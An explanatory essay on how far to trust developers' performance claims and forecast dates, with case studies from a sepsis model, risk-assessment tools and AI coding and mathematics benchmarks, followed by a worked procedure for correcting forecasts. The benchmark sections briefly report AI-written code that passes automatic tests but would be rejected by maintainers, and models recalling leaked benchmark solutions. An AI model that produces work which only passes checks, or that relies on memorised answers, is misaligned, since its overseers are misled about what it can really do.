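Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals, developed a model that warns doctors which patients are at risk. One measure of such a model is how often it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported 76–83%, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary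 Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found only 63%.

The study covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alerts for 6,971 patients. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had failed to give antibiotics promptly in only 183 of the 843 cases the model caught, so most of the correct alerts added little.

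Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false alarms, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and it could not improve the 63%, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, attributed the discrepancy to how Epic defined sepsis, not to a miscalculation. He explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. The model was therefore trained to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at the time they recognised it. Epic had used data from 405,000 patient encounters, but a larger sample would not have corrected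 the definition.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) later measured how much the model depended on what doctors had already done. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they scored it on 77,582 hospital stays, using three cut-off times.

| Predictions included | Score |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 87% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
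| Only those before any sign of treatment, such as a blood test or antibiotics | 47% |

The model did no better than guessing before doctors had started to act. It also had less data about each patient at that stage, so leakage may not explain the whole drop in performance.

Outside test results are sometimes close to the developer's. Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 and reported scores of 83–86%. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 82–92% on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The old version scored 65–84% in the same test, depending on the health system. Epic's original figures may therefore have been about right for some hospitals, and the 2021 result may have been worse than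 average.

The choice of measure can matter more than who does the testing. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays. It scored 86% when they used one prediction per stay, as most studies do, but 62% when they used predictions from throughout each stay. The usual method gave six false alerts for every correct one, and the other gave 24. The usual method ignores false alerts that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Its results also look better because most patients without sepsis have short stays, which leave less time for false alerts.

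A model's score also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found that the second version scored 85%, 89% or 94% on the same patients under three established definitions, so a developer could truthfully report any of these figures.

### When designers test their own tools

The sepsis model is only one product, and it may be well known because its developer's results differed so much from those of outside tests. A broader comparison comes from psychiatry and criminal justice, where clinicians use checklists and scoring formulas to judge whether someone is likely to become violent. In *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013) collected results for nine of these tools, covering 30,165 people in 104 samples. For 12 of the samples, a designer of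 the tool had helped conduct the study.

In studies by the tools' designers, the odds that a tool would flag someone who later offended were 6.22 times the odds that it would flag someone who did not. In independent studies, the ratio was 3.08. If a tool flags half of the people who do not offend, a ratio of 6.22 means that it flags 86% of those who do, while a ratio of 3.08 means that it flags 75%.

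The evidence is weaker than these ratios suggest. About 40% of the independent samples were for three tools that none of the designers' samples covered, so part of the gap may come from comparing different tools. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when Singh and colleagues counted people at moderate risk as unflagged.

If the gap is real, it could arise without dishonesty. Designers may train assessors better and follow the manual more closely, in which case their figures would be right for careful use but too high for ordinary use. They may also leave disappointing results unpublished. Singh and colleagues found no evidence that training explained the gap, but many studies did not report whether assessors had been trained. None of the 25 studies involving a tool's designer or translator disclosed that connection as a conflict of interest.

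### A mathematics score that users could not reproduce

In December 2024 OpenAI said that its o3 model could answer 25% of the questions on FrontierMath. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released model the following April and measured about 10%, according to Dataconomy (2025). In the December test OpenAI let the model use a great deal of computing on each question, and the version it later released was tuned for chat and other products. OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The 25% figure may well have been accurate, but ordinary users did not have the system that achieved it.

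Epoch AI was only partly independent of OpenAI. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark.

A forecast that starts from a flattering score can still be accurate. The AI Digest's respondents could have relied on OpenAI's announcement, yet their median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right, because progress closed the gap between OpenAI's score and outside results within a year.

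### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source software projects. An AI system reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and a program then runs tests the system has not seen. Someone who takes a score of 60% to mean that AI can resolve 60% of real problems is assuming that the projects would accept every change that passes.

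In March 2026 METR reported how automatic scores for AI-written code changes compared with human review. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, and they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke something else or failed to solve the problem.

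These figures account for maintainers also rejecting human work. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, passes the automatic tests on 50 and has 18 changes accepted. Its corrected acceptance rate is 18 ÷ 0.68, or about 26%, so the gap is 24 points instead of 32. In METR's data, the correction reduced the average gap from 35 points to 24. If maintainers approved some of the human changes because they recognised them, the 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller.

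The agents also had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after a reviewer objects. METR says better instructions might fix many of the problems, and it does not claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may be quite different for models from late 2026.

METR also estimated the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests, but only about eight minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because the benchmark has few very short or very long tasks. In The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, says such gaps close fast because AI capabilities double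 every three to six months.

Going from eight minutes to 50 takes about 2.6 doublings, or roughly eight to 16 months at that pace. A forecaster who mistook the automatic score for the maintainers' judgement would expect acceptable code about a year too early. The error would be larger if acceptance rates are rising more slowly than test scores, but METR found only weak evidence that they are.

### Tests that reject correct answers

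The same benchmark can also make AI look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a programmer who solved the problem using another name would have failed.

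About 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, are faulty. A system that failed all of them could score at most 84%. The AI Digest's respondents had forecast a score of 88% for the end of 2025, so faulty tests may partly explain why their forecast was too high.

OpenAI also found leakage, which raises scores instead of lowering them. The training data for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had evidently included some of the original human solutions, because all three models could recall details of them. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only the task's identification number.

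Nobody has measured whether overly strict or overly lenient tests cause the larger error. OpenAI's engineers reviewed only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so they were more likely to find overly strict tests. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed changes that had passed, where they could find only overly lenient tests. METR also had them review some failed changes from 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. But METR didn't choose those changes at random or limit them to especially hard tasks.

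OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, some because the tests are too strict and others because they let incomplete solutions pass. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that failed every broken task could not have scored above about 70%, so the best model must have passed some of them. It may have passed because the tests were lenient, or it may have guessed what they required or seen the answers.

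A model can also score below its ability because the tester's tools are poor. In February 2026 Epoch AI improved its scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results, and raised the limits on how much text models could process. Scores on the benchmark then rose significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, although the models were the same. METR's study used results from before this upgrade, and those results tended to be lower than the developers' own. An outside tester may report a lower score than the developer because the tester got less out of the model than a skilled user would.

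### What to ask about a reported score

A forecaster can learn a good deal about a score by asking the developer a few questions:

- What did the system have to do to pass, and would a user accept the same result?
- When did the test cases become public, and could the system have seen the answers in training? Kapoor and Narayanan propose a form on which researchers explain why they think there was no leakage. It can't prevent false claims, but it gives outsiders specific statements to check.
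- How many versions did the developer try on these cases, and how many attempts and how much computing did each answer take?
- Can customers use the same model with the same tools?
- How well do competent people score under the same rule?
- Has anyone checked a random sample of both the passes and the failures by hand?
- Has anyone without a stake in the result tested the system where people will use it? Wong and colleagues advise each hospital to test the sepsis model on its own patients, because even the improved version performed very differently from one health system to another.

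## How to adjust one developer's claim, step by step

Good answers to those questions establish what a system can do now. When a developer says it will do something new in twelve months, a planner must also decide which date to plan around. This procedure converts the developer's date into a median, a range and a probability that the result never arrives. The arithmetic takes a few minutes, and most of the work is finding the developer's old claims.

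Each step uses the same invented example, in which an engineer at a software company announces that the company's AI agent will "handle refunds by itself within a year".

### 1. Rewrite the claim so that it can be scored

A scorable version might be "Twelve months from now, customers will be able to buy an agent that correctly settles, without human help, at least 95% of an online shop's refund requests over a month." The engineer didn't mention the 95% threshold or the one-month period, so the planner should ask whether she accepts them. If she won't answer, the planner has to choose the threshold and period, preferably before seeing how the agent is doing.

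In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* interprets this as a system that could automate three kinds of work: AI research, the remote part of scientific research at any one company in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood will count the prediction as false if AI obviously cannot do any of these by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Redwood took it to mean a probability of about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%.

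Redwood also worked backwards to earlier checkpoints. For powerful AI to arrive in March 2027 after fairly smooth progress, AI should by September 2026 have been completing most engineering tasks that would take a person at an AI company many months. OpenAI's figures for July 2026 show that most of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention, which suggests that at least one leading company was well behind that schedule. Checkpoints like these let a planner react before the deadline. But Redwood reconstructed them, so a missed checkpoint counts less against Anthropic than if Anthropic had published it.

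Rewriting a claim can also make it easier to meet. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, notes in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) that tasks that are easy to specify are disproportionately easy for AI. An agent could resolve 95% of requests and still mishandle the angry customers a shop most wants to keep.

### 2. Label it as a test score, a dependable product or an economic effect

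The engineer's claim about the refund agent concerns a dependable product. A promise of 95% on a benchmark of refund conversations would concern a test score, and a promise that shops would halve their support staff would concern an economic effect.

The label matters because the same forecaster can be too cautious about one type and too hopeful about another. In January 2026 Cotra gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and the same chance of organising a birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year. In July several systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad. By mid-August she had found no clear case of an AI organising such a party, although every part of the job seemed within reach. She judged that milestones across all her categories were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. A planner who applied that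 average to every category would underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and overestimate its progress in party planning.

Sometimes even three labels are too few, because predictions with the same label can turn out differently. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, scored its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports on two economic measures. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion, while OpenAI's valuation rose to $500 billion, as predicted, but several months late.

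### 3. Collect the speaker's past claims of that type

The planner needs every product deadline the engineer has given that has already passed, including those she still hasn't met. It helps to choose a search rule first, such as checking all the company's announcements from the past five years, because a search from memory will mostly turn up embarrassing misses.

Few speakers keep such a list, but State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes its record of 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Such a count is not enough for the next step, because it treats a result that comes a week late the same as one that comes ten years late.

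For example, the forecaster Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* correctly marks this as false. Yet AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem only nine months after the deadline. Setting aside which model would do it, McLau's forecast was far closer than the typical AI researcher's.

### 4. Compute the log delay ratios

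Suppose the search finds four product claims, all of which eventually came true. The calculation uses natural logarithms, and the variances in the next step are on the same scale.

| Past claim | Months claimed | Months taken | Delay ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about orders | 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Changing delivery addresses | 12 | 24 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| Booking returns | 6 | 18 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
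| Translating conversations | 9 | 9 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The average is 0.55, and e^0.55 is about 1.73, so the engineer's products have typically taken 73% longer than she said.

If she also had an overdue product, the average would include its ratio so far and would therefore be a minimum. A product the company has abandoned counts toward the chance of "never" in the last step instead.

Programmers have used the same idea for their own schedules. In *Evidence Based Scheduling* (Joel on Software, 2007), the programmer Joel Spolsky divides each estimate by the actual time, which gives the inverse of the delay ratio. He finds that most developers misjudge the scale of the work consistently, with results such as 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Their estimates are easy to correct, unlike those of a developer whose results range from 0.1 to 13, even if that developer's average is good.

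### 5. Pull the average towards the reference class

Four claims are few, and the engineer may have had bad luck with some of them. Her record therefore needs to be combined with that of similar speakers, such as engineers at other companies who announce AI products. The adjusted average is

m = w x̄ + (1 − w) μ, with w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ² ÷ n).

The symbols mean:

- **m**: the best estimate of the speaker's typical log delay ratio
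- **x̄**: the average log delay ratio in the speaker's own record, here 0.55
- **μ**: the average for the reference class, here 0.3, which corresponds to results that take 35% longer than claimed
- **σ²**: the variance of one speaker's log delay ratios around that speaker's own average, here 0.25
- **τ²**: the variance of the speakers' true averages around μ, here 0.16
- **n**: the number of claims in the speaker's record, here 4
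- **w**: the weight on the speaker's own record, between 0 and 1

The average of n claims contains some luck, with a variance of σ² ÷ n. Real differences between speakers have a variance of τ². The weight w is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences. For the engineer,

w = 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.25 ÷ 4) = 0.72,

m = 0.72 × 0.55 + 0.28 × 0.3 = 0.48.

Since e^0.48 is about 1.6, the correction factor is 1.6 and the median for her 12-month claim is about 19 months.

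The two variances should come from the class, because four claims are too few to estimate σ² well. The planner can compute the variance within each speaker's record and average the results to get σ². The variance of the speakers' observed averages will be larger than τ², because luck also affects each average. If each speaker made four claims, luck adds σ²/4. If the averages have a variance of 0.22 and σ²/4 is about 0.06, τ² is about 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16.

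The table shows what the same average of 0.55 would imply if it came from a shorter or longer record. The next step explains the ranges.

| Past claims | Weight on own record | Factor | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 16 months | 7–37 months |
| 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 18 months | 8–38 months |
| 4 | 0.72 | 1.6 | 19 months | 10–39 months |
| 20 | 0.93 | 1.7 | 20 months | 11–39 months |

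With these variances, the class average carries the same weight as σ² ÷ τ² ≈ 1.6 past claims, so a speaker's own record outweighs it once it includes two claims. Spolsky's company built a harsher rule into its scheduling software, described in *Evidence-Based Scheduling*. If a developer has completed fewer than six features, the software adds six invented results typical of a very poor estimator. This protects a manager who would be badly hurt by a late delivery, but it will make the forecast dates for most newcomers too late.

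Some evidence suggests that this kind of adjustment improves forecasts. In *Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen, Indahl and Sjøberg applied a related formula to estimates based on the most similar past projects. Suppose the three most similar projects needed 5.7 hours per function point, a unit for how much a program does, while all comparable projects averaged 17.5. If the correlation between such estimates and the actual figures has been 0.5, the formula moves the estimate halfway to the average, to 11.6. The adjustment reduced the average error in all five sets of projects they tried, from 39% to 31% of the actual effort in one and from 154% to 106% in another. However, they mostly tested the method on the projects they had used to set it up, and in the first set productivity estimates improved by less than a third of what theory predicted.

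People do not reliably make this adjustment by instinct. When Jørgensen and colleagues gave 38 students two similar projects and the averages for larger groups, eight based their estimates on the two projects alone. Seven of them stuck with this method even after hearing that such estimates had been very inaccurate.

### 6. Report a range and a chance of "never"

The uncertainty has two parts. The engineer's next claim will differ from her typical one, with variance σ², and the planner does not know her typical ratio exactly. Together they give a variance of

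s² = σ² + 1 ÷ (1 ÷ τ² + n ÷ σ²) = 0.25 + 0.045 = 0.295,

so s is about 0.54. In a normal distribution, 80% of outcomes fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre. The range therefore runs from 12 × e^(0.48 − 0.70) to 12 × e^(0.48 + 0.70), or about 10 to 39 months. Most of the width comes from σ², which is why even twenty past claims would hardly narrow it.

Ranges built from past errors tend to contain the true value more often than ranges built on judgement. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg asked 13 software professionals for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the effort each of a series of tasks needed. On the last five tasks, these ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. Ranges built from each person's own earlier errors contained it 82% of the time, but were about twice as wide. Both methods fell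 short of 90%, which is not surprising with so few past errors.

A planner with a long record can read the range directly from the past ratios, by cutting off the lowest and highest tenths, instead of assuming a normal distribution. Jørgensen and Sjøberg compared the two methods on 145 software tasks, using ranges meant to contain the true value 60% of the time. Ranges based on percentiles of past errors contained it 58% of the time, compared with 81% for ranges that assumed a normal distribution, because most errors were small and a few were very large.

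So far the range covers only claims that come true eventually. Suppose one in ten products in the reference class never appeared, because the company dropped them or found they could not be built. The planner then multiplies each probability by 0.9:

| Refund agent on sale by | Probability |
|---|---|
| Month 12, as claimed | 17% |
| Month 24 | 59% |
| Month 39 | 81% |
| Never | 10% |

With this chance included, the probability that the agent has arrived passes 50% at about 21 months. It never exceeds 90%, so a shop that needs more certainty needs another supplier or a plan that works without the agent.

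### How far a claim should move a belief

The procedure assumes that the engineer's date carries information, and sometimes it carries very little. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will have a working product by December, and the company then announces that it will. How much this should change the planner's mind depends on how often the company would make the announcement in each case. If it would do so 90% of the time when the product is on course and 60% of the time when it is not, then

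probability after the claim = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 27%.

If the company would make an unfounded announcement only 9% of the time, the probability would rise to 71%. A confident tone doesn't change the probability unless the company sounds less confident when it is bluffing.

When both figures are the same, the claim is not evidence either way. Each year from 2019 to 2023, Musk forecast that Tesla would achieve some version of full self-driving that year. A listener in 2023 had no reason to think he would have spoken differently if the software had been years away, so the forecast was barely a reason to expect it sooner. Multiplying his predicted wait by a correction factor would not have helped much either. When a speaker's predicted times are unrelated to the actual ones, it is better to ignore the claim and start from how long such achievements usually take.

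When a developer announces readily, the lack of an announcement can be more informative than a claim. If the company in the example makes no announcement, the planner's estimate should fall from 20% to about 6% (0.02 ÷ 0.34), because a company that announces so readily must have had some reason not to.

Repeating a claim adds almost no evidence for it. A planner who treated three announcements by the same company as independent would raise the 20% to 46%, but a company that bluffs in one announcement will probably bluff in the others. Claims from several executives also add little if they have all read the same internal forecast. After adjusting the date with the six steps, a planner should not also raise the probability of success because the engineer made the claim, since the adjusted date already takes the claim into account.

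### Where the procedure goes wrong

A record of four claims may contain less information than it seems to. If one difficult component delayed all the engineer's products, her errors are related, and Jørgensen and Sjøberg suggest giving such cases less weight. A common method replaces n, the number of claims, with n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the correlation between the errors. With r = 0.5, four claims count as 1.6, the weight on her record falls from 0.72 to 0.51, and the median falls from 19 months to 18.

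The choice of reference class matters most when the developer has no track record. If the class average were 0 or 0.7 instead of 0.3, the median for a newcomer's 12-month claim would be 12 or 24 months instead of 16. For the engineer with four past claims, the median would be about 18 or 22 months.

Vague wording can cause larger errors. In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would launch "unsupervised" self-driving as a paid service in Austin in June. The service opened on 22 June with a safety monitor in the passenger seat. It was on time if "unsupervised" meant that nobody sat behind the wheel, but late if it meant that nobody was watching. If similar ambiguity changed the ratio for the engineer's one punctual product from 1 to 4, the median for the refund agent would rise from 19 months to 25. When the choice of interpretation changes the median that much, the planner should report both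 results.

If a developer has learned to allow more time for delays, her past delay ratios overstate the correction she needs now, because they measure the bias that remained after the smaller allowance she used to make. Jørgensen and Sjøberg recommend setting the average error to zero but keeping the spread if there is good reason to think the estimator is now unbiased. For the refund agent, that gives a median of 12 months and a range of about 6 to 24 months.

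The AI Futures Project's forecasts show how easily someone could correct for the same delay twice. At the end of December 2025 the group moved its dates later, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, put his own forecast at "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*. In February 2026 the group estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It reasonably applied this ratio to the original scenario rather than to its later dates. The adjusted scenario puts the rise from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of in 2027.

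Kokotajlo had already taken the slow progress into account when he set his new date for automated coding, late 2029. Applying the same ratio to that date would have counted the slow progress twice and given late 2031. By April he had moved the date earlier, to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

A developer can admit to past errors and still keep making them. In July 2023, Musk said he had been wrong in the past and might be wrong again, but still forecast that Tesla's software would drive better than a human by the end of that year. Claims made since the admission are better evidence of whether a developer has corrected the error than the admission itself, even if there are only one or two of them.

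A planner who adjusts for an engineer's record and then again for the planning fallacy and the winner's curse may count the same delays twice. Suppose the planner multiplies the engineer's 12-month estimate by 1.6 for her record, by 1.3 because software projects usually overrun, and by 1.42 because her company won the contract against four competitors. The estimate becomes about three years. But if her earlier products also involved forgotten work and competitive bids, the 1.6 already includes the delays they caused.

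The planner should add an extra correction only for a cause of error that did not affect the past claims. Suppose the engineer gave the earlier dates, but the chief executive chose the new one by taking the earliest of five teams' estimates. The engineer's record doesn't account for the effect of that choice, so the planner should either correct for it separately or, better, find the executive's own record.

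All six steps assume that future delays will resemble past ones, which may not hold if the pace of progress changes. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. If the estimate is right, this acceleration was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The group that had measured a 65% pace nine months earlier now expected AI to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027.

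The 65% was not necessarily a mistake. It averaged 15 predictions for 2025, grouped by category, and a plain average of the same predictions gave 75%. But it covered a period before AI had sped up research very much, so nobody could have predicted the acceleration from it.

For the refund agent, if the pace of progress doubled, the factor would halve from 1.6 to 0.8, and the median would fall to just under 10 months. This adjustment is right only if the engineer assumed the old pace when she gave her date. If she was already counting on better tools, the planner has no reason to shorten the forecast further. So the planner should ask her what pace she assumed.

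If she doesn't know, the range should get wider, but its median should stay the same. *Overconfident Pessimism* argues that people often take not knowing how to do something as evidence that it is far away. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew two years later, a delay ratio of 0.04. In the refund example, doubling σ² to 0.5 leaves the median at about 19 months but widens the 80% range to 7 to 49 months.

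### Why one discount for all AI claims would have backfired

If a planner reacted to Simon's chess forecast and Musk's cars by skipping the procedure and discounting every AI forecast by the same amount, forecasts of test scores would often have become less accurate. We can check this with the AI Digest's survey about progress in 2025. If everything takes 1.6 times as long as forecast, and scores rise in a straight line, each benchmark should gain over the year only about 63% (1 ÷ 1.6) of what respondents expected.

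| Benchmark | Median forecast | Discounted forecast | Result | Error before discount | Error after discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.91 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.22 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 75.6% | 80.9% | +7.1 points | −5.3 points |
| Cybench | 62% | 51.9% | 82% | −20 points | −30.1 points |
| OSWorld | 60% | 46.7% | 72.6% | −12.6 points | −25.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 25.8% | 40.7% | −0.7 points | −15 points |

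The discount would have slightly improved the one forecast that was too high and worsened the other four. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* likewise finds little reason for forecasters as a group to adjust much for past overshooting. The discount would have done more harm in the contests that began in 2021 and 2022, because most of their forecasts of test scores were already far too low. Progress has since stayed so fast that AI systems reach near-maximum scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

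Applying the same discount to every forecast fails because it corrects for an error that only some groups make. Reading company leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked fairly well, but most panels of outside forecasters expected AI to reach test scores later than it did. Todd, for example, forecast in August 2025 that AI would reach a given FrontierMath score in 16 months, but it took about four. Multiplying his 16 months by 1.6 would have moved the date to October 2027, almost two years after AI reached the score.

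## Forecasting practices that reduce the bias

The six-step procedure corrects a developer's date after the announcement, but forecasters can also remove some of the bias while making the forecast. Which practice to use depends on the cause of the error. A practice that helps people remember work they would otherwise forget, for example, will not stop them exaggerating to investors.

### Reference class forecasting

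Reference class forecasting is a formal way to take the outside view, meant mainly to counter the planning fallacy. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) explained why thinking harder about a plan works less well. A strike, a late delivery or bad weather may each be unlikely, but at least one such problem often occurs. If a project faces 20 independent risks of 5% each, the chance that at least one happens is 64%. Adding slack rarely corrects for this, because planners stay too close to their original estimate.

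Kahneman and Tversky proposed five steps, which they illustrated with a publisher forecasting a book's sales:

1. Choose a class of similar books.
2. Find the average and spread of their sales. Here the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new book, here 12,000.
4. Judge how predictable sales are. The publisher thinks he could tell which of two manuscripts would sell better 80% of the time, which gives a rough correlation of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 between his predictions and actual sales.
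5. Move the estimate towards the class average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

If sales were completely unpredictable, the publisher should forecast 4,000 for every book. The correlation also limits how much he can narrow his range. Under standard assumptions, his range should be √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8 times as wide as the range for the whole class, so knowing the book well narrows it by only a fifth.

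The first step, choosing a reference class, is often the hardest, and a new technology may seem to have none. Kahneman and Tversky suggested forecasting the percentage overrun instead of the cost, because teams with very different projects make similar planning mistakes. The delay ratio similarly allows comparison between claims about different AI technologies.

The procedure's inventors pointed out in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated it. Jørgensen concluded in a 2014 review that software estimates become more accurate when developers use data from similar projects. Checklists of easily forgotten activities also help, but many companies use neither.

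### Official uplifts

Flyvbjerg developed a version for public works. Planners rank the overruns of similar past projects and add enough to the budget to cover a chosen share of them. The UK Department for Transport published guidance based on this method in 2004, and the engineering firm Ove Arup soon applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The line's budget was £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. Arup calculated that £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance.

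The line that opened in 2014 cost £628 million in 2004 prices, though it was not quite the one Arup had reviewed. The adjustment was in the right direction but far too small. We can't conclude from a single project that the 80% was wrong, since one in five projects should exceed the higher figure. Arup had also warned that its figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects about to start construction and this one was at an earlier stage.

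The UK government's *Green Book* (2026) requires officials to adjust their forecasts for all significant public spending. They must increase estimated costs and durations and reduce estimated benefits, based on their own organisation's past forecast errors. An organisation with no such record can use generic percentages from HM Treasury's supplementary guidance, *Optimism Bias*, which places software in the category "equipment and development". These percentages come from a 2002 study of large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. The Treasury put the guidance on its current web page in April 2013 and lists no update since.

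| Equipment and development projects | Starting uplift | Uplift if the causes are well managed |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 54% | 10% |
| Capital cost | 200% | 10% |

Officials start from the higher figure, the average past overrun measured from an early version of the business case. They reduce it as they deal with known causes of overruns, such as vague requirements. A software project planned at £10 million and 12 months therefore starts at £30 million and about 18 months. If the team can show it has dealt with half the causes, the estimate falls to £20 million and about 15 months.

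An uplift of 200% is far above the average software overrun of about 30%. The figures do not necessarily conflict, because the Treasury's category also includes manufactured equipment and "leading edge" projects. But a planner who used the wrong figure would get an estimate that was off by a factor of more than two.

Adding an uplift to a forecast corrects it without making the forecaster less optimistic. *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* found optimism about costs, schedules and benefits at every stage of a project. Engineers who know that a manager will add 54% to their estimates also have a reason to quote shorter times.

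### The long tail of IT overruns

Raising an estimate by the average overrun gives little protection against the worst cases. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) found that overruns follow a power law, so very large ones are rare but much more common than a normal distribution implies.

Suppose one project in ten overruns by more than 50%, and overruns twice as large are a quarter as common. Then one project in 40 overruns by more than 100%, and one in 1,000 by more than 500%. If errors were normally distributed around zero, with the same one in ten above 50%, only about one in 200 would exceed 100% and practically none would exceed 500%.

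Such a tail makes a small reference class misleading. In this example, a planner who collected 20 past projects would have a 60% chance of finding none that overran by more than 100%. The *Green Book* also warns that ranges and 90% limits often miss rare, extreme costs. A buyer who could not survive such an overrun is safer paying in stages, with the right to stop, than relying on an estimate of the tail.

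The data in a reference class can also be wrong. A planner who used the Standish Group's disputed 1994 figures would add 89% to a budget, about three times what the other surveys support.

### Predictions about cultured meat

Ordinary software projects may be too easy a reference class for a product that depends on unsolved technical problems. Developers' predictions about cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, provide another reference class. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021) gathered 273 public predictions, mainly from companies and a few researchers. By January 2022, 90 predictions about when the meat would be on the market could be scored. Ten were right, and the other 80 were all too optimistic.

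Even the 11% success rate overstates how accurate the forecasts were. The analysis lists nine of the successes, and three of those were only predictions that a product would take "at least" some number of years. Another was Eat Just's announcement that it would sell a chicken nugget, made the same week as the first sale. The company lost money on that sale, which took place at a private club in Singapore in December 2020.

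The collection is not a systematic sample, and many of its predictions were too vague to score confidently. The scored predictions, like Armstrong and Sotala's list of failed predictions, overrepresent claims with short horizons.

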